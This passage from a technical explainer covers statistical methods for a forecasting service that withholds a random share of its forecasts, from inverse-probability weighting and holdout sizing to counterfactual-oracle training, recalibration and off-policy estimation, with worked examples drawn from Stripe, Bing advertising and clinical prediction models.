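When rates differ, the withheld cases no longer resemble the population. Under the best allocation, the roughly 1,570 withheld people would suffer about 23 events. That is a raw rate of 1.5%, almost as far below the true 2.0% as the misleading 1.4% from exposed cases. To correct this, the service weights each withheld case by 1/ε(x), where ε(x) is the withholding rate for a person with characteristics x:

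f̂ = (1/N) · Σ Yᵢ / ε(xᵢ)

The sum is over the withheld cases, and Yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Each person enters the holdout set with probability ε(x) and, if included, is weighted by 1/ε(x), so on average everyone counts once. In the example, a high-risk case represents 136 people and a low-risk case represents 60, and the expected estimate is again 2.0%.

The method requires a withholding rate above zero for everyone, and the service must know each rate. If doctors can quietly overrule the draw for patients they are worried about, nobody knows the true rates and the weights are wrong. The groups don't have to be accurate. If an outdated score puts someone in the wrong group, the weight is still right because the draw used that group's rate, so the estimate is noisier but not biased.

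The payments company Stripe has used such a scheme against card fraud. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat explains that Stripe's model scores each payment and blocks those above a threshold, 50 in the example. Stripe never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. The simplest remedy is to let 5% of these payments through at random and give each a weight of 20. Manapat prefers a rate that falls as the score rises, so that many payments just above 50 get through but only one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those scoring 100. The system records the probability it used for every payment.

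When Stripe tracked the model's performance this way over a rolling 90 days, the estimates jumped whenever a payment let through at a rate of one in 10,000 entered or left the window, because each such payment has a weight of 10,000.

The invented service would have the same problem if it withheld only one in 10,000 high-risk forecasts, or about one a year. In nine years out of ten, no high-risk person whose forecast was withheld would suffer the event, and the estimated average risk would be about 0.9%. In most of the remaining years, one such person would, and the estimate would be about 10.9%. These estimates average out at the true 2.0%, but each is too far from it to be useful.

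The allocation formula suggests that the share of payments let through should fall much less steeply with the score than Stripe's does. If the score were the percentage chance of fraud and all payments were the same size, a payment scoring 99 should get through about one-seventh as often as one scoring 50. Manapat's illustrative rates fall 500-fold, from 5% at a score of 50 to 0.01% at 100. Stripe had a reason to concentrate on payments near the threshold, where it was least sure of the decision. But a very low rate for the highest scores relies on the model's confidence, which the data should help test.

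A service can limit the weights by setting a minimum rate. Henderson and colleagues include this option in their method, which selects risky returns more often but still gives an unbiased estimate, though with more variance. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) instead keeps the sampling rates unchanged and raises very small probabilities to a threshold when calculating the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. If the invented service drew high-risk cases at 0.01% but weighted them as though the rate had been 0.1%, its estimate of the average risk would be about 1.0% in expectation, half the true figure.

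Making a new draw for each attempt can also make the true rate differ from the stated one. Someone with a 5% chance per try of getting a blocked payment through has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Manapat therefore recommends treating a whole checkout session as one case.

### Changing the rate over time

A service can also vary its withholding rate over time. In the earlier model of steady drift, the number of withheld cases needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the speed of drift. If the invented service's no-forecast risk starts to move by 0.4 points a year instead of 0.2, the service must withhold 2% of forecasts instead of 1% to keep its typical error at 0.37 points. It can lower the rate again once its estimates have settled.

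The withholding rate shouldn't fall to zero in quiet periods, but a low minimum rate won't be enough to detect a change quickly. At 0.5%, a jump in the no-forecast risk from 2% to 3% would raise the expected number of events in the holdout set from 10 to 15 a year. Even if the risk stayed at 2%, chance would produce 15 or more events in about one year in 12. The signal to withhold more will usually have to come from elsewhere, such as a new treatment, a change in who comes to the clinic, or a shift in outcomes among the far more numerous exposed cases.

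Pooling periods with different withholding rates can reverse a result. Suppose the invented service withholds 10% of forecasts in its first half-year and 1% in its second. The risk without a forecast is 1% in the first half-year and 3% in the second, and forecasts prevent 30% of events throughout. Most withheld cases come from the safer half-year, so the pooled event rate is 1.2% among withheld cases and 1.4% among cases where the forecast was issued, and the forecasts appear to do harm. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* reports that Microsoft's experimenters found it easy to pick the wrong winner this way when they gradually increased the share of users who saw a new version.

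*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a well-known medical case. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It succeeded less often overall (78% against 83%) because doctors had mostly used the less invasive procedure on small stones. Weighting each withheld event by the inverse of the withholding rate solves the service's problem. The 50 events from the first half-year count ten times each and the 15 from the second count 100 times each, for a total of 2,000 events among 100,000 people.

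### When early outcomes steer the rate

A different bias arises when the service sets its rate according to outcomes in the holdout set and then pools the cases as if it had fixed the rate in advance. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the final average is too high in expectation if a high early average leads to a smaller second sample, and too low if it leads to a larger one. This happens because a larger second sample does more to dilute a chance error in the first.

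Suppose the invented service withholds 100 high-risk forecasts in its first year and expects 11 events. If more than 11 occur, it stops withholding from this group. Otherwise, it withholds another 100 the next year. The pooled estimate will average about 11.6%, although the true risk is 11%. If the service instead treats more than 11 events as a sign of drift and withholds 200 forecasts in the second year, the pooled estimate will average about 10.8%. These biases are smaller than the random error in a single estimate, and Denrell notes that the bias disappears as samples grow. But it lasts longest in small groups, such as the high-risk group here, which has the most at stake.

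Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a related result for procedures that collect more data from whichever option looks best so far. The plain average for each option is biased downward if the number of cases collected from it depends on its own earlier outcomes. A service can avoid this bias by tying its withholding rate to the calendar or to signals from outside the holdout set.

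If the service wants to react to withheld outcomes, it can estimate the risk separately for each year and average the estimates with weights fixed in advance. Each year's estimate is unbiased as long as that year's rate is above zero, so the average is unbiased too. But this average is noisier than a pooled estimate. If the service cuts its second-year sample to 25 high-risk people after a bad first year, an equal average of the two years has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 for pooling all 125 cases.

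## Training the predictor on few withheld cases

A service can estimate an average risk just by counting events, but to give each person a separate forecast it has to fit a model. Many models learn in small steps, adjusting their parameters after each case. If the service withholds 1% of forecasts (ε = 1%), about 99 in 100 cases are unusable for these adjustments, because the forecast may have changed the outcome.

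### One training step

The service computes a forecast q for one person and stores it with the person's recorded characteristics before randomly drawing whether to withhold it. If the service releases the forecast, it does not train on the outcome. If it withholds the forecast, it waits for the outcome Y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and measures the error with a loss function, such as half the squared error, (q − Y)²/2. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, η, sets how far they move.

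Let D be the gradient of a withheld case for one parameter, with mean μ and variance σ², and let Z be 1 if the draw withholds the case and 0 if not. The service could skip exposed cases, or it could also multiply each withheld gradient by 1/ε to make up for the missing ones. Because Z is independent of D:

| Rule | Gradient used | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip exposed cases | ZD | εμ | εσ² + ε(1 − ε)μ² |
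| Skip them and scale by 1/ε | ZD/ε | μ | {σ² + (1 − ε)μ²} / ε |

Scaling makes the average gradient equal to the one the service would get if it could see everybody's outcome without a forecast, but it increases the noise in proportion. With or without scaling, the variance divided by the squared mean is (σ²/μ² + 1 − ε)/ε, so scaling adds no information. The two rules produce identical models if the service multiplies the step size by ε when it scales. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, similarly note that such a factor can be merged into the step size.

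Scaling updates without reducing the step size can be harmful. Suppose a model gives everyone the same forecast, currently 1.4%, and uses a step size of 0.001. One event raises the forecast to 1.5% if the service only skips exposed cases, but to about 11% if it also scales the update by 100. The factor 1/ε is useful when the withholding rate differs between people or periods, because cases then need different weights, which can't be achieved with a single step size.

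### When a zero reward adds noise

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle gets zero reward whenever people read its answer. If the system learns by differentiating the scoring rule, this has the same effect as skipping the case, since a reward fixed at zero has a gradient of zero. However, many training programs also carry over part of the previous step or shrink all parameters slightly at every step, even when the gradient is zero. If 1% of cases are withheld (ε = 1%), this would happen about 99 times between one withheld case and the next, so the program should skip the whole step when people read the answer instead of entering a zero reward.

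Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the zeros. The system tries answers at random and makes an answer more likely if its reward R exceeds a baseline b. The update is (R − b)·s, where s is the change in the parameters that would make the chosen answer more likely. Averaged over the answers the system might try, s is zero, so the baseline doesn't affect the average update. But if the system subtracts b in every episode, each exposed episode, where R is zero, contributes −b·s, which moves the parameters in a random direction.

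Suppose the answers tried are so similar that scores vary mainly because outcomes do. Let A be the mean score in withheld episodes, τ² its variance, and v the variance of s. The variance of the update is then approximately:

- ετ²v if the system skips exposed episodes and uses A as the baseline in withheld ones;
- ε{τ² + (A − b)²}v + (1 − ε)b²v if it gives zero reward in exposed episodes and subtracts b in all of them.

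If the baseline b equals A, the zero rewards from exposed episodes add (1 − ε)A²v. If b = 0, the exposed episodes add nothing, but the withheld ones lose the benefit of a baseline. The best compromise is b = εA, the average reward over all episodes, which still adds ε(1 − ε)A²v.

For the invented service, with a no-forecast risk of 2% and negative squared error as the score, A is about −0.02 and τ about 0.13. At ε = 1%, subtracting A in every episode roughly triples the variance, so the service would need about three times as many cases for equally precise updates. The best compromise adds only 2% to the variance. Adding 1 to the score in withheld episodes, so that good answers earn a positive reward, leaves the best answer unchanged but raises A to 0.98. Subtracting A everywhere then multiplies the variance by more than 5,000, and even the best compromise multiplies it by 54. The zeros in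 exposed episodes never bias the average update, but they can make it very noisy. Skipping those episodes avoids this problem whatever constant the score includes.

### A small experiment with an oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of the profit it would have made if the forecast were hidden, plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 that would have been correct if hidden therefore led to a profit of 7.8 when it was public.

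The network's squared error fell to zero in withheld episodes but not in exposed ones. Under the experiment's rule, publishing a perfect forecast of the unpublished profit raises the actual profit 30% above it, so the squared error in exposed episodes should settle at about 19 if all companies come up equally often. This isn't a failure of training, because the network was meant to predict profits when no forecast is published. Had it learned from profits after publication instead, it would have drifted towards the only forecast that comes true when published, which is 1.75 times the unpublished profit, or 10.5 for the company above.

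The horizontal axis of their graph counts only withheld episodes. Collecting a thousand of these takes about 100,000 episodes in total at ε = 1%, and about a million at ε = 0.1%. At 1%, the public reads the other 99,000 forecasts, the earliest of which come from a nearly untrained network. If the network forecasts zero profit for a company that would otherwise have earned 20, the forecast cuts the company's profit to 14. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai similarly warns that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly while it is still adjusting to a change.

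The experiment also makes learning look easier than it usually is. Each company's unpublished profit is a fixed number, so a single withheld episode reveals it exactly, whereas a single yes-or-no outcome reveals very little about a 2% risk. If companies come up at random, seeing all 26 takes about 100 withheld episodes on average.

### What theory guarantees

Label-efficient prediction is the branch of learning theory that deals with forecasters who see only some of the outcomes. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, derived matching upper and lower limits on how well such a forecaster can do. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* sets out an algorithm for choosing among K candidate predictors, which could be last year's model and several possible replacements. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and each round has three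 steps:

1. Pick a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and use its forecast.
2. With probability ε, observe the outcome.
3. After observing an outcome, multiply each candidate's weight by e^(−η × loss/ε), where the loss lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise leave the weights alone.

A forecasting service must withhold a forecast to observe the outcome that occurs without it. The theory counts losses in every round, including those where the forecast is exposed. In those rounds, it compares the forecast with the outcome that would have followed without it, which nobody observes. Outcomes may depend on earlier forecasts, but not on the current one.

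Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single candidate. With n rounds, m observed outcomes on average and a suitable η,

expected regret ≤ n · √(2 ln K / m)

The bound per forecast is √(2 ln K / m), where K is the number of candidates and m is the number of withheld forecasts. The service observes outcomes only for withheld forecasts, so the bound depends on m and not on n, the total number of forecasts. When the service withholds 1% of forecasts (ε = 1%), the bound is ten times as high as if it could observe every outcome. Increasing K from 10 to 100 raises the bound by only 41%.

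With ten candidates and 1,000 withheld cases, the bound on regret is 0.068 per forecast. This is useless for a rare event, because forecasting zero risk for everybody gives an average squared error of only 0.02 when the true risk is 2%. The bound falls below 0.02 after about 11,500 withheld cases, which takes 11.5 years if 1% of forecasts are withheld.

The bound is so weak because it holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one designed to defeat the algorithm. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, explain that observing outcomes by coin flip is the best strategy in that worst case, but easier cases need fewer observations. Their algorithm observes an outcome with probability roughly 4x(1 − x), where x is the weighted share of candidates that predict the event. It nearly always observes the outcome when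 the weight is split evenly, and does so about 4% of the time when 99% of the weight is on one side. If one candidate is better than the rest by an average of Δ in every round, about √n/Δ² outcomes are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A service could apply this idea by withholding forecasts mainly where its candidate models disagree. But the theory covers yes-or-no predictions, and for a 2% risk most sensible candidates would predict "no" for nearly everybody, so they would rarely disagree. Withholding almost every forecast on which the models disagree would also concentrate the harm on people whose risk is uncertain.

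Mitra and Gopalan prove a better guarantee for cases where the best candidate's losses vary little, as they do with rare events. But with ten candidates, a 2% risk and ε = 1%, the condition in their main theorem holds only from roughly 20 billion forecasts.

Regret measures how much worse a predictor does than the best fixed candidate. In a stable world, average regret shrinks to zero even if the number of observed outcomes grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of forecasts, so a service could withhold a smaller and smaller share of its forecasts. But if the risk drifts, even the best fixed candidate may predict poorly.

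### What 20 events a year can support

*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) reviews statisticians' more practical rules for the size of a training set. The oldest rule requires at least ten events per predictor. Later work recommended up to 20, although five can be enough when predictors are weakly correlated and the fitting method penalises large coefficients. By these rules, the invented service's 20 events a year at ε = 1% could support one to four predictors.

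Newer criteria by Riley and colleagues take account of how well the predictors explain the outcome. They require little overfitting, a small gap between the model's apparent and true fit, and an accurate estimate of the average risk. Limiting overfitting usually takes the most cases:

n = p / {(S − 1) · ln(1 − R²/S)}

Here p is the number of parameters and R² is the Cox–Snell measure of how much variation the model explains. S is the shrinkage factor, usually set at 0.9, meaning the fitted effects are about 10% too large on average. For a 2% risk, R² can't exceed about 0.18. If the invented service's predictors reach 15% of that maximum, each parameter needs about 330 withheld cases, so a year at ε = 1% provides enough cases for three parameters and a year at 10% provides enough for 30.

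Four medical studies show what these criteria require in practice. *Development and validation of a prognostic score for TIPS placement* concerns deaths after a procedure for liver disease, and *Development and validation of a prognostic model* concerns long COVID. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* predicts coronary artery disease, and *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* describes a planned model of adverse pregnancy outcomes. The last two columns give the time the invented service would need to observe the same number of events.

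| Outcome | Parameters | Cases required | Events | Time at ε = 1% | Time at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death after liver procedure | 7 | 595 | 78 | 4 years | 5 months |
| Long COVID symptoms | 12 | 1,006 | 222 | 11 years | 13 months |
| Coronary artery disease | 32 | 1,756 | 183 | 9 years | 11 months |
| Adverse pregnancy outcomes | 118 | 12,196 | 927 | 46 years | 4.6 years |

The long COVID model needs more events than the coronary model despite having fewer parameters, because its outcome is more common and its developers set a stricter limit on overfitting. The coronary study was right to count all 32 candidate parameters before choosing among them, because trying out predictors and discarding most of them also produces overfitting.

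These are minimum sizes. Shamsutdinova and colleagues distinguish between a sample that is large enough on average and one that gives an acceptable model with high probability, such as 80%. The second standard is more relevant because a service gets only one holdout set per period, but it requires more cases.

### Overfitting

A model fitted to too few events picks up chance patterns, which makes its forecasts too extreme. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, measured this in simulations where the true risks were known. With 200 patients and a 10% risk (about 20 events), a penalised logistic regression had a typical calibration slope of 0.72 to 0.75. The slope is 1 when the forecasts are spread correctly, and at 0.75 their log-odds are spread a third too widely. At that slope, if the average risk is 2%, someone with a forecast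 of 10% has a true risk of about 7%.

Results improved only slowly as cases were added. With 3,000 patients and a 3% risk, or about 90 events, the regression and the two best pretrained models met Ebrahim's standard for average risk, level and slope in only 35% to 50% of samples.

The pretrained models were tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained on millions of simulated data tables. Their slopes were clearly better than the regression's only with 200 patients and a 3% risk, or about six events, although pretraining could in principle have made up for a shortage of local cases. Even with 3,000 patients, one of the models, TabICLv2, estimated the average risk at about 2.3% instead of 3%, largely because of a setting fixed by its developers.

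Christiano is more optimistic in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He expects a sophisticated system that also learns from unlabelled data to need about as much data as one that uses no labels, so a shortage of labels wouldn't be decisive. That may be right for learning which patients resemble each other, but it is less convincing for learning the current level of risk in a particular place, because a model can't learn that from simulated tables or from records without outcomes.

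### Correcting an older model

A service can manage with far fewer withheld cases if it doesn't start from nothing. It can fit the full model to the clean data from before deployment and use the withheld cases only to correct it:

log-odds(new forecast) = a + b × log-odds(old forecast)

Logistic recalibration estimates two numbers, a and b, instead of dozens. Changing a raises or lowers all the forecasts, and changing b stretches or compresses the differences between them. The method works when the relative importance of the predictors has stayed about the same, as in level drift.

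Twenty events give only rough estimates of even two numbers, the intercept a and the slope b. With b fixed at 1, the standard error of a is about 1/√(number of events), or 0.22, the same as the relative error of the average risk. The standard error of b is about the same if the old forecasts' log-odds have a standard deviation of around 1, so a true slope of 1 could easily be estimated as 0.6 or 1.4. With 200 events, both standard errors fall to 0.07.

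A full correction can therefore replace a small error with a larger one. A partial correction is safer. If the level of risk typically shifts by t on the log-odds scale between refits, the service should apply this share of the estimated shift:

t² / (t² + 1/number of events)

When t = 0.2, the share is 44% with 20 events and 89% with 200. Suppose the old model predicts 15 events among the year's withheld cases and 21 occur. A full correction would raise everyone's odds by 40%, but the partial correction raises them by 16%.

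Ebrahim tested full corrections of level and slope, measuring the average gap between predicted and true risk. For a pretrained model with data from 500 patients and a 10% risk, correcting on another 100 patients widened the gap from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. For a regression fitted to 200 patients at a 3% risk, correcting on 500 patients, with about 15 events, narrowed the gap from 1.9 to 0.8 points. But when the regression and the two best pretrained models already had data from 3,000 patients, correcting on 500 widened the gap by 0.4 to 1.1 points. More flexible corrections, which fitted a whole curve, did worst.

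Updating a model with about 15 events can thus improve it if it is bad but make it worse if it is good. In Ebrahim's real data sets, recalibration was most useful when the event rate differed between populations. None of the models handled that difference without recalibration, and using data from 500 local patients largely corrected the error. An outdated forecast has a similar problem if the overall level of risk has changed.

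Ebrahim also tried recalibrating only when a statistical test found an error in level or slope. This protects good models, but with only 20 events the test will often miss a real shift, and the service would then leave the forecast uncorrected. The partial correction avoids this all-or-nothing choice, but it requires a rough idea of how far risks usually move.

### Testing on the same few cases

A model nearly always scores better on the cases that trained it than on new ones. Setting aside half of a year's withheld cases for testing would leave about ten events for training and ten for testing. It is better to score the stored forecast q on each withheld case before training on that case. Every case can then be used for both training and testing, and no forecast comes from a model that has already trained on its outcome. However, the average score describes a series of slightly different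 models, not just the latest one.

Testing remains noisy however the service arranges it. Suppose it compares two models, one that gives everybody the correct 2.0% and another that gives everybody a misleading 1.4%. The correct model has the lower squared error if more than 17 events occur among 1,000 withheld cases. In more than a fifth of years, fewer than 17 occur by chance, and the misleading model scores better. Comparing many versions on the same cases and keeping the best makes the problem worse, because the best score is partly due to luck and overstates how well that version is likely to do next year.

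Testing whether forecasts are too extreme takes even more data. The developers of the long COVID model calculated that they needed 988 patients to measure its calibration slope to within about 0.18 either way. At their event rate, that is around 217 events, which the invented service would take 11 years to collect at ε = 1%. Shamsutdinova and colleagues point out that a larger training set doesn't make an independent test more precise.

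### Forgetting old cases at the right speed

A model that keeps learning gradually replaces old evidence with new, and the step size determines how fast. In the simplest case, the service gives everyone one forecast and updates it after each withheld case:

q ← q + η(Y − q)

Each new case reduces the influence of all earlier ones by a factor of 1 − η, so the evidence behind the forecast is on average about 1/η withheld cases old. If the risk moves by d a year and the service withholds n cases a year,

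mean squared error ≈ ηf(1 − f)/2 + {d/(ηn)}²

A larger step size η increases the first part, which is noise, and reduces the second, which is the lag behind the current risk. The best η is the cube root of 4d²/{n²f(1 − f)}. With a drift of 0.2 percentage points a year, the best η is 0.00093 at ε = 1% and 0.00020 at ε = 10%. The evidence is then on average 13 months old at ε = 1% and six months old at ε = 10%. The typical errors are 0.37 and 0.17 percentage points respectively, the same as with the best fixed window of past cases.

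Automatically scaling updates by 1/ε has another drawback. It would make the steps ten times as large when 1% of forecasts are withheld as when 10% are, but the best ratio in these figures is about 4.6. A service that withholds fewer forecasts should accept older evidence, but scaling keeps the evidence equally old at both rates.

A model with many parameters forgets more about some groups than others. If a tenth of people are in a high-risk group, they provide only about 100 of the 1,000 withheld cases a year, and updates on the other 900 can alter parameters that the group's forecasts also depend on. Mixing stored cases into each round of training helps preserve what the model learned about the group. These can include cases from before deployment, as long as the service corrects for their outdated level of risk.

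Christiano usually assumes that the learner also uses information about time, so it can follow a trend instead of lagging behind it. With 20 events a year, the yearly trend estimated from even five years of withheld cases has a standard error of about 7% of the risk. The drift in this example is about 10% of the risk per year, so the service could barely distinguish it from no trend.

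## Using the outcomes of published forecasts as well

At ε = 1%, the invented service records about 20 events a year among its 1,000 withheld cases and nearly 1,400 among its 99,000 exposed cases. Training only on withheld cases discards the larger group because those outcomes occurred after a forecast was published. They can still make the estimate of the no-forecast risk considerably more precise if the service knows how its forecasts change what people do, but a small holdout set provides little evidence of whether the service is right about that effect.

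### Why the obvious weight fails

A service can weight withheld cases by the inverse of their withholding rate, but weighting exposed cases in the same way estimates the with-forecast risk, g, rather than f. Each exposed case had a 99% chance of exposure, so it counts 1/(1 − ε) = 1.01 times. The 1,386 exposed events then become 1,400 among 100,000 people, which gives 1.4%. No choice of ε turns this into f, because the weights only correct for who is in the sample, and the exposed people were already typical of the population but had received a forecast.

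An importance weight is the probability of a case under the condition of interest, divided by its probability under the condition that produced the data. If the condition of interest is that nobody gets a forecast, an exposed case has probability zero, so its weight is zero. A withheld case has probability 1 under that condition and ε in the data, so its weight is 1/ε. The weighted estimate therefore uses only the withheld cases and is the same as the holdout estimate.

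### Weighting by what people did

An exposed case can get a useful weight if the service looks at what the person did after the forecast. Suppose a forecast affects the outcome only by changing whether people take precautions, and the service records who takes them. An exposed person who took none then tells us as much about the unprotected risk as a withheld person who took none. There are simply too few of them, since 40% of exposed people take no precautions, compared with 80% of people without a forecast. The service corrects the proportions with the weight

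w(a) = (probability of action a without a forecast) / (probability of action a with a forecast)

It learns the numerator from withheld cases and the denominator from exposed ones. People who took precautions get a weight of 0.20/0.60 = 1/3, and people who took none get 0.80/0.40 = 2. The estimate is then

0.60 × 1/3 × 0.8% + 0.40 × 2 × 2.3% = 2.0%

which is f. If habits vary with recorded characteristics, the service needs both probabilities for each kind of person.

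Unequal weights waste some data. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weights, describes as the number of independent observations that would give the same variance as the weighted sample. For n cases whose weights average 1, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives it as

n_eff = n / (1 + variance of the weights)

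The variance of the weights is 0.67, so the 99,000 exposed cases count as about 59,400, or 60% of their number. This suggests a standard error of 0.057 percentage points. The true figure is 0.061, because the formula ignores outcomes and most events happen to people with the larger weight. The service also has to estimate the 20% from 1,000 withheld people, which raises the standard error to 0.064.

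From withheld cases alone it was 0.44. Matching 0.064 by withholding more forecasts would take about 48,000 withheld cases a year and cause about 290 extra bad outcomes instead of six. The gain is so large because the holdout set is now needed only to estimate how often people take precautions unprompted, which about 200 of the 1,000 do, rather than to estimate a 2% risk from 20 events.

Advertising systems have used this form of off-policy estimation, which means estimating what would happen under one way of acting from data gathered under another. Bottou and colleagues studied the minimum score an advert needs for a prominent place on Bing's search pages. They multiplied the minimum by a random factor on each of 22 million pages, then reweighted the pages to estimate how many clicks other settings would have produced. Clicks on a separate slice of traffic, where the minimum was cut by 18%,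 closely matched their estimate. Users can't see the scores and respond only to the adverts on the page, so Bottou and colleagues could also weight by the adverts shown, which let them use the same data to estimate the effects of a much wider range of settings.

### Three ways to go wrong

The method requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the recorded action. In the work of Bottou and colleagues, revenue did not meet this requirement, because the scores determine both which adverts appear and the price of each click. Weighting by the adverts alone would have given the wrong revenue, so they included the prices of the clicked adverts in the weights. A hospital will often lack a record this complete of how its staff responded to a score.

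Suppose the invented service's forecasts also prompt an unrecorded response that cuts every exposed person's risk by a tenth. Exposed people's risks become 0.72% with recorded precautions and 2.07% without, and the weighted estimate falls to 1.80%. Its 95% interval is about 1.68% to 1.92%, which excludes the true 2.0%.

In principle the service can test for this by comparing people who took the same action with and without a forecast. Of the 1,000 people whose forecasts were withheld, about 800 take no precautions. About 18 of those 800 suffer the event, compared with the 17 or so we would expect from the exposed records. Chance alone typically moves the count by four, so the test is nearly useless with a sample this small.

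There must also be no unrecorded reason for acting. Suppose a fifth of people take precautions unprompted because of a symptom that nobody records, and their risk with precautions is 1.6%. Everyone else has a risk of 2.1% without precautions and 0.6% with them. The no-forecast and with-forecast risks are still 2.0% and 1.4%. But two-thirds of the exposed people who took precautions don't have the symptom and acted because of the forecast. Their low risk lowers the group's average, so the weighted estimate is 1.87% rather than 2.0%. Clinicians' unrecorded reasons for treating a patient could bias the estimate in the same way.

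Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, cover both problems with one condition, which they call "no direct effect". Once you know a person's characteristics and recorded action, also knowing whether they got a forecast must not help you predict the outcome. They study recommender systems with thousands of items, where they weight by something like a film's genre instead of the film itself. They show that the bias is small if the direct effect is small, or if the record nearly identifies which choice the system made. A more detailed record can therefore reduce the bias, but it also makes the weights more uneven, so Saito and Joachims sometimes leave out details on purpose and accept some bias in return for less noise.

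Finally, every action that people take without a forecast must also occur among people with one. Exposed outcomes are therefore less useful for estimating f when the forecast is more persuasive. In the pre-eclampsia example, nearly every woman whom the score flags gets aspirin, so hardly any exposed outcomes show what happens without it. Suppose 99% of the invented service's exposed people took precautions instead of 60%. The 990 who took none would each need a weight of 80, and the effective sample size would fall to about 1,550. The standard error would be 0.38 points, hardly better than the holdout set's 0.44.

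### Taming extreme weights

The simplest remedy for very large weights is to cap them, which is called clipping. In the example with weights of 80, a cap of 10 would make the estimate much steadier but would also lower it to 0.39%.

Bottou and colleagues use a more honest version, which drops the cases above the ceiling and calculates how much they could have changed the estimate. Here the lower limit is 0.16%, and the upper limit is about 4.2% if the service is confident that the unprotected risk is no higher than 5%. This interval is too wide to be useful for forecasting, but its width correctly reflects the shortage of unprotected people among the exposed. Collecting more of the same data would reduce only the ordinary sampling error, which they report separately.

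The exact ceiling seems to matter little when the weights are moderate. In simulations of an advertising system, *Beyond IPS* (2026) found that ceilings of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within 0.52 percentage points of each other. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) tested rules for choosing whom to treat under a budget. The main tests limited weights to 50 by design, and clipping made no difference. When Li let the weights reach 200, clipping reduced the typical relative error from 11.1% to 9.0%.

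Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, so that an unusually large total cancels out. According to *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), this self-normalised version works even when the weights are known only up to a common factor. It introduces some bias but can greatly reduce noise. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) tested it on rankings of 14 items, where weights become extreme. The mean squared error fell from 314.8 to 10.6, although the squared bias rose from 1.0 to 4.0.

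Bottou and colleagues warn against self-normalising when the data leave some conditions poorly explored. Suppose, for example, that every exposed person in the invented service took precautions. Each would have a weight of 0.2, and the plain estimate would be 0.16%. The weights would average 0.2 instead of 1, a clear sign that 80% of the no-forecast population was missing. Self-normalising removes that sign and gives 0.8%, which is believable but is only the risk with precautions.

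The worst results in Li's benchmark came when the probabilities behind the weights had to be estimated. Weighting missed the true value by more than 10% in 6.3% of the test settings with exact probabilities, and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones. Li calls this a hard case, because the rules that generated the data were difficult to reconstruct. But the invented service also has to estimate its probabilities, and it has only 1,000 people from whom to learn how each kind of person behaves without a forecast.

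The effective sample size is not a dependable warning of large errors either. In Li's tests, it helped to tell risky data sets from safe ones, but did little to show which estimates to trust within a single data set. When Li assumed the same probability of treatment for everybody, the relationship reversed, and errors were largest where the estimated effective sample size was highest.

### What "doubly robust" buys

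A service can also fit a model of the risk, m(x, a), for a person with characteristics x who takes action a. Averaging its predictions over the actions people would take without a forecast gives m̄(x), an estimate of that person's no-forecast risk. A doubly robust estimate starts from this prediction and uses the weighted outcomes only to correct its errors:

f̂ = (1/n) · Σ { m̄(xᵢ) + w(xᵢ, aᵢ) · [Yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

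The sum is over the n exposed cases, with outcomes Yᵢ. If the risk model is right, the errors in square brackets average zero, so mistakes in the weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the correction removes any bias from the risk model. In the table, the wrong model puts the risks at 1% with precautions and 2% without, and the wrong weights assume that half of exposed people take precautions.

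| | Weighting alone | Risk model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Risk model wrong | 2.00% | 1.80% | 2.00% |
| Weights wrong | 1.66% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Both wrong | 1.66% | 1.80% | 1.94% |

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) reports that quite often neither part is accurate in practice, so the last row may be the most relevant. Even then, the error shrinks, because the remaining error depends on the product of the two parts' errors. Li found that when estimates replaced exact probabilities, the typical relative error of the doubly robust method stayed at about 4%, while that of weighting alone nearly doubled or more.

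The name suggests more than a forecasting service gets, though. In most off-policy problems, the analyst chooses the new way of acting and so knows its probabilities exactly. Here the new way of acting is whatever people do without a forecast, and both halves of the formula depend on it. If the service assumes that 30% of people take precautions unprompted instead of 20%, every method in the table gives 1.85% at best. The method also fails to correct for the unrecorded precaution, because the risk model is fitted to the same exposed people, and the estimate is again 1.80%.

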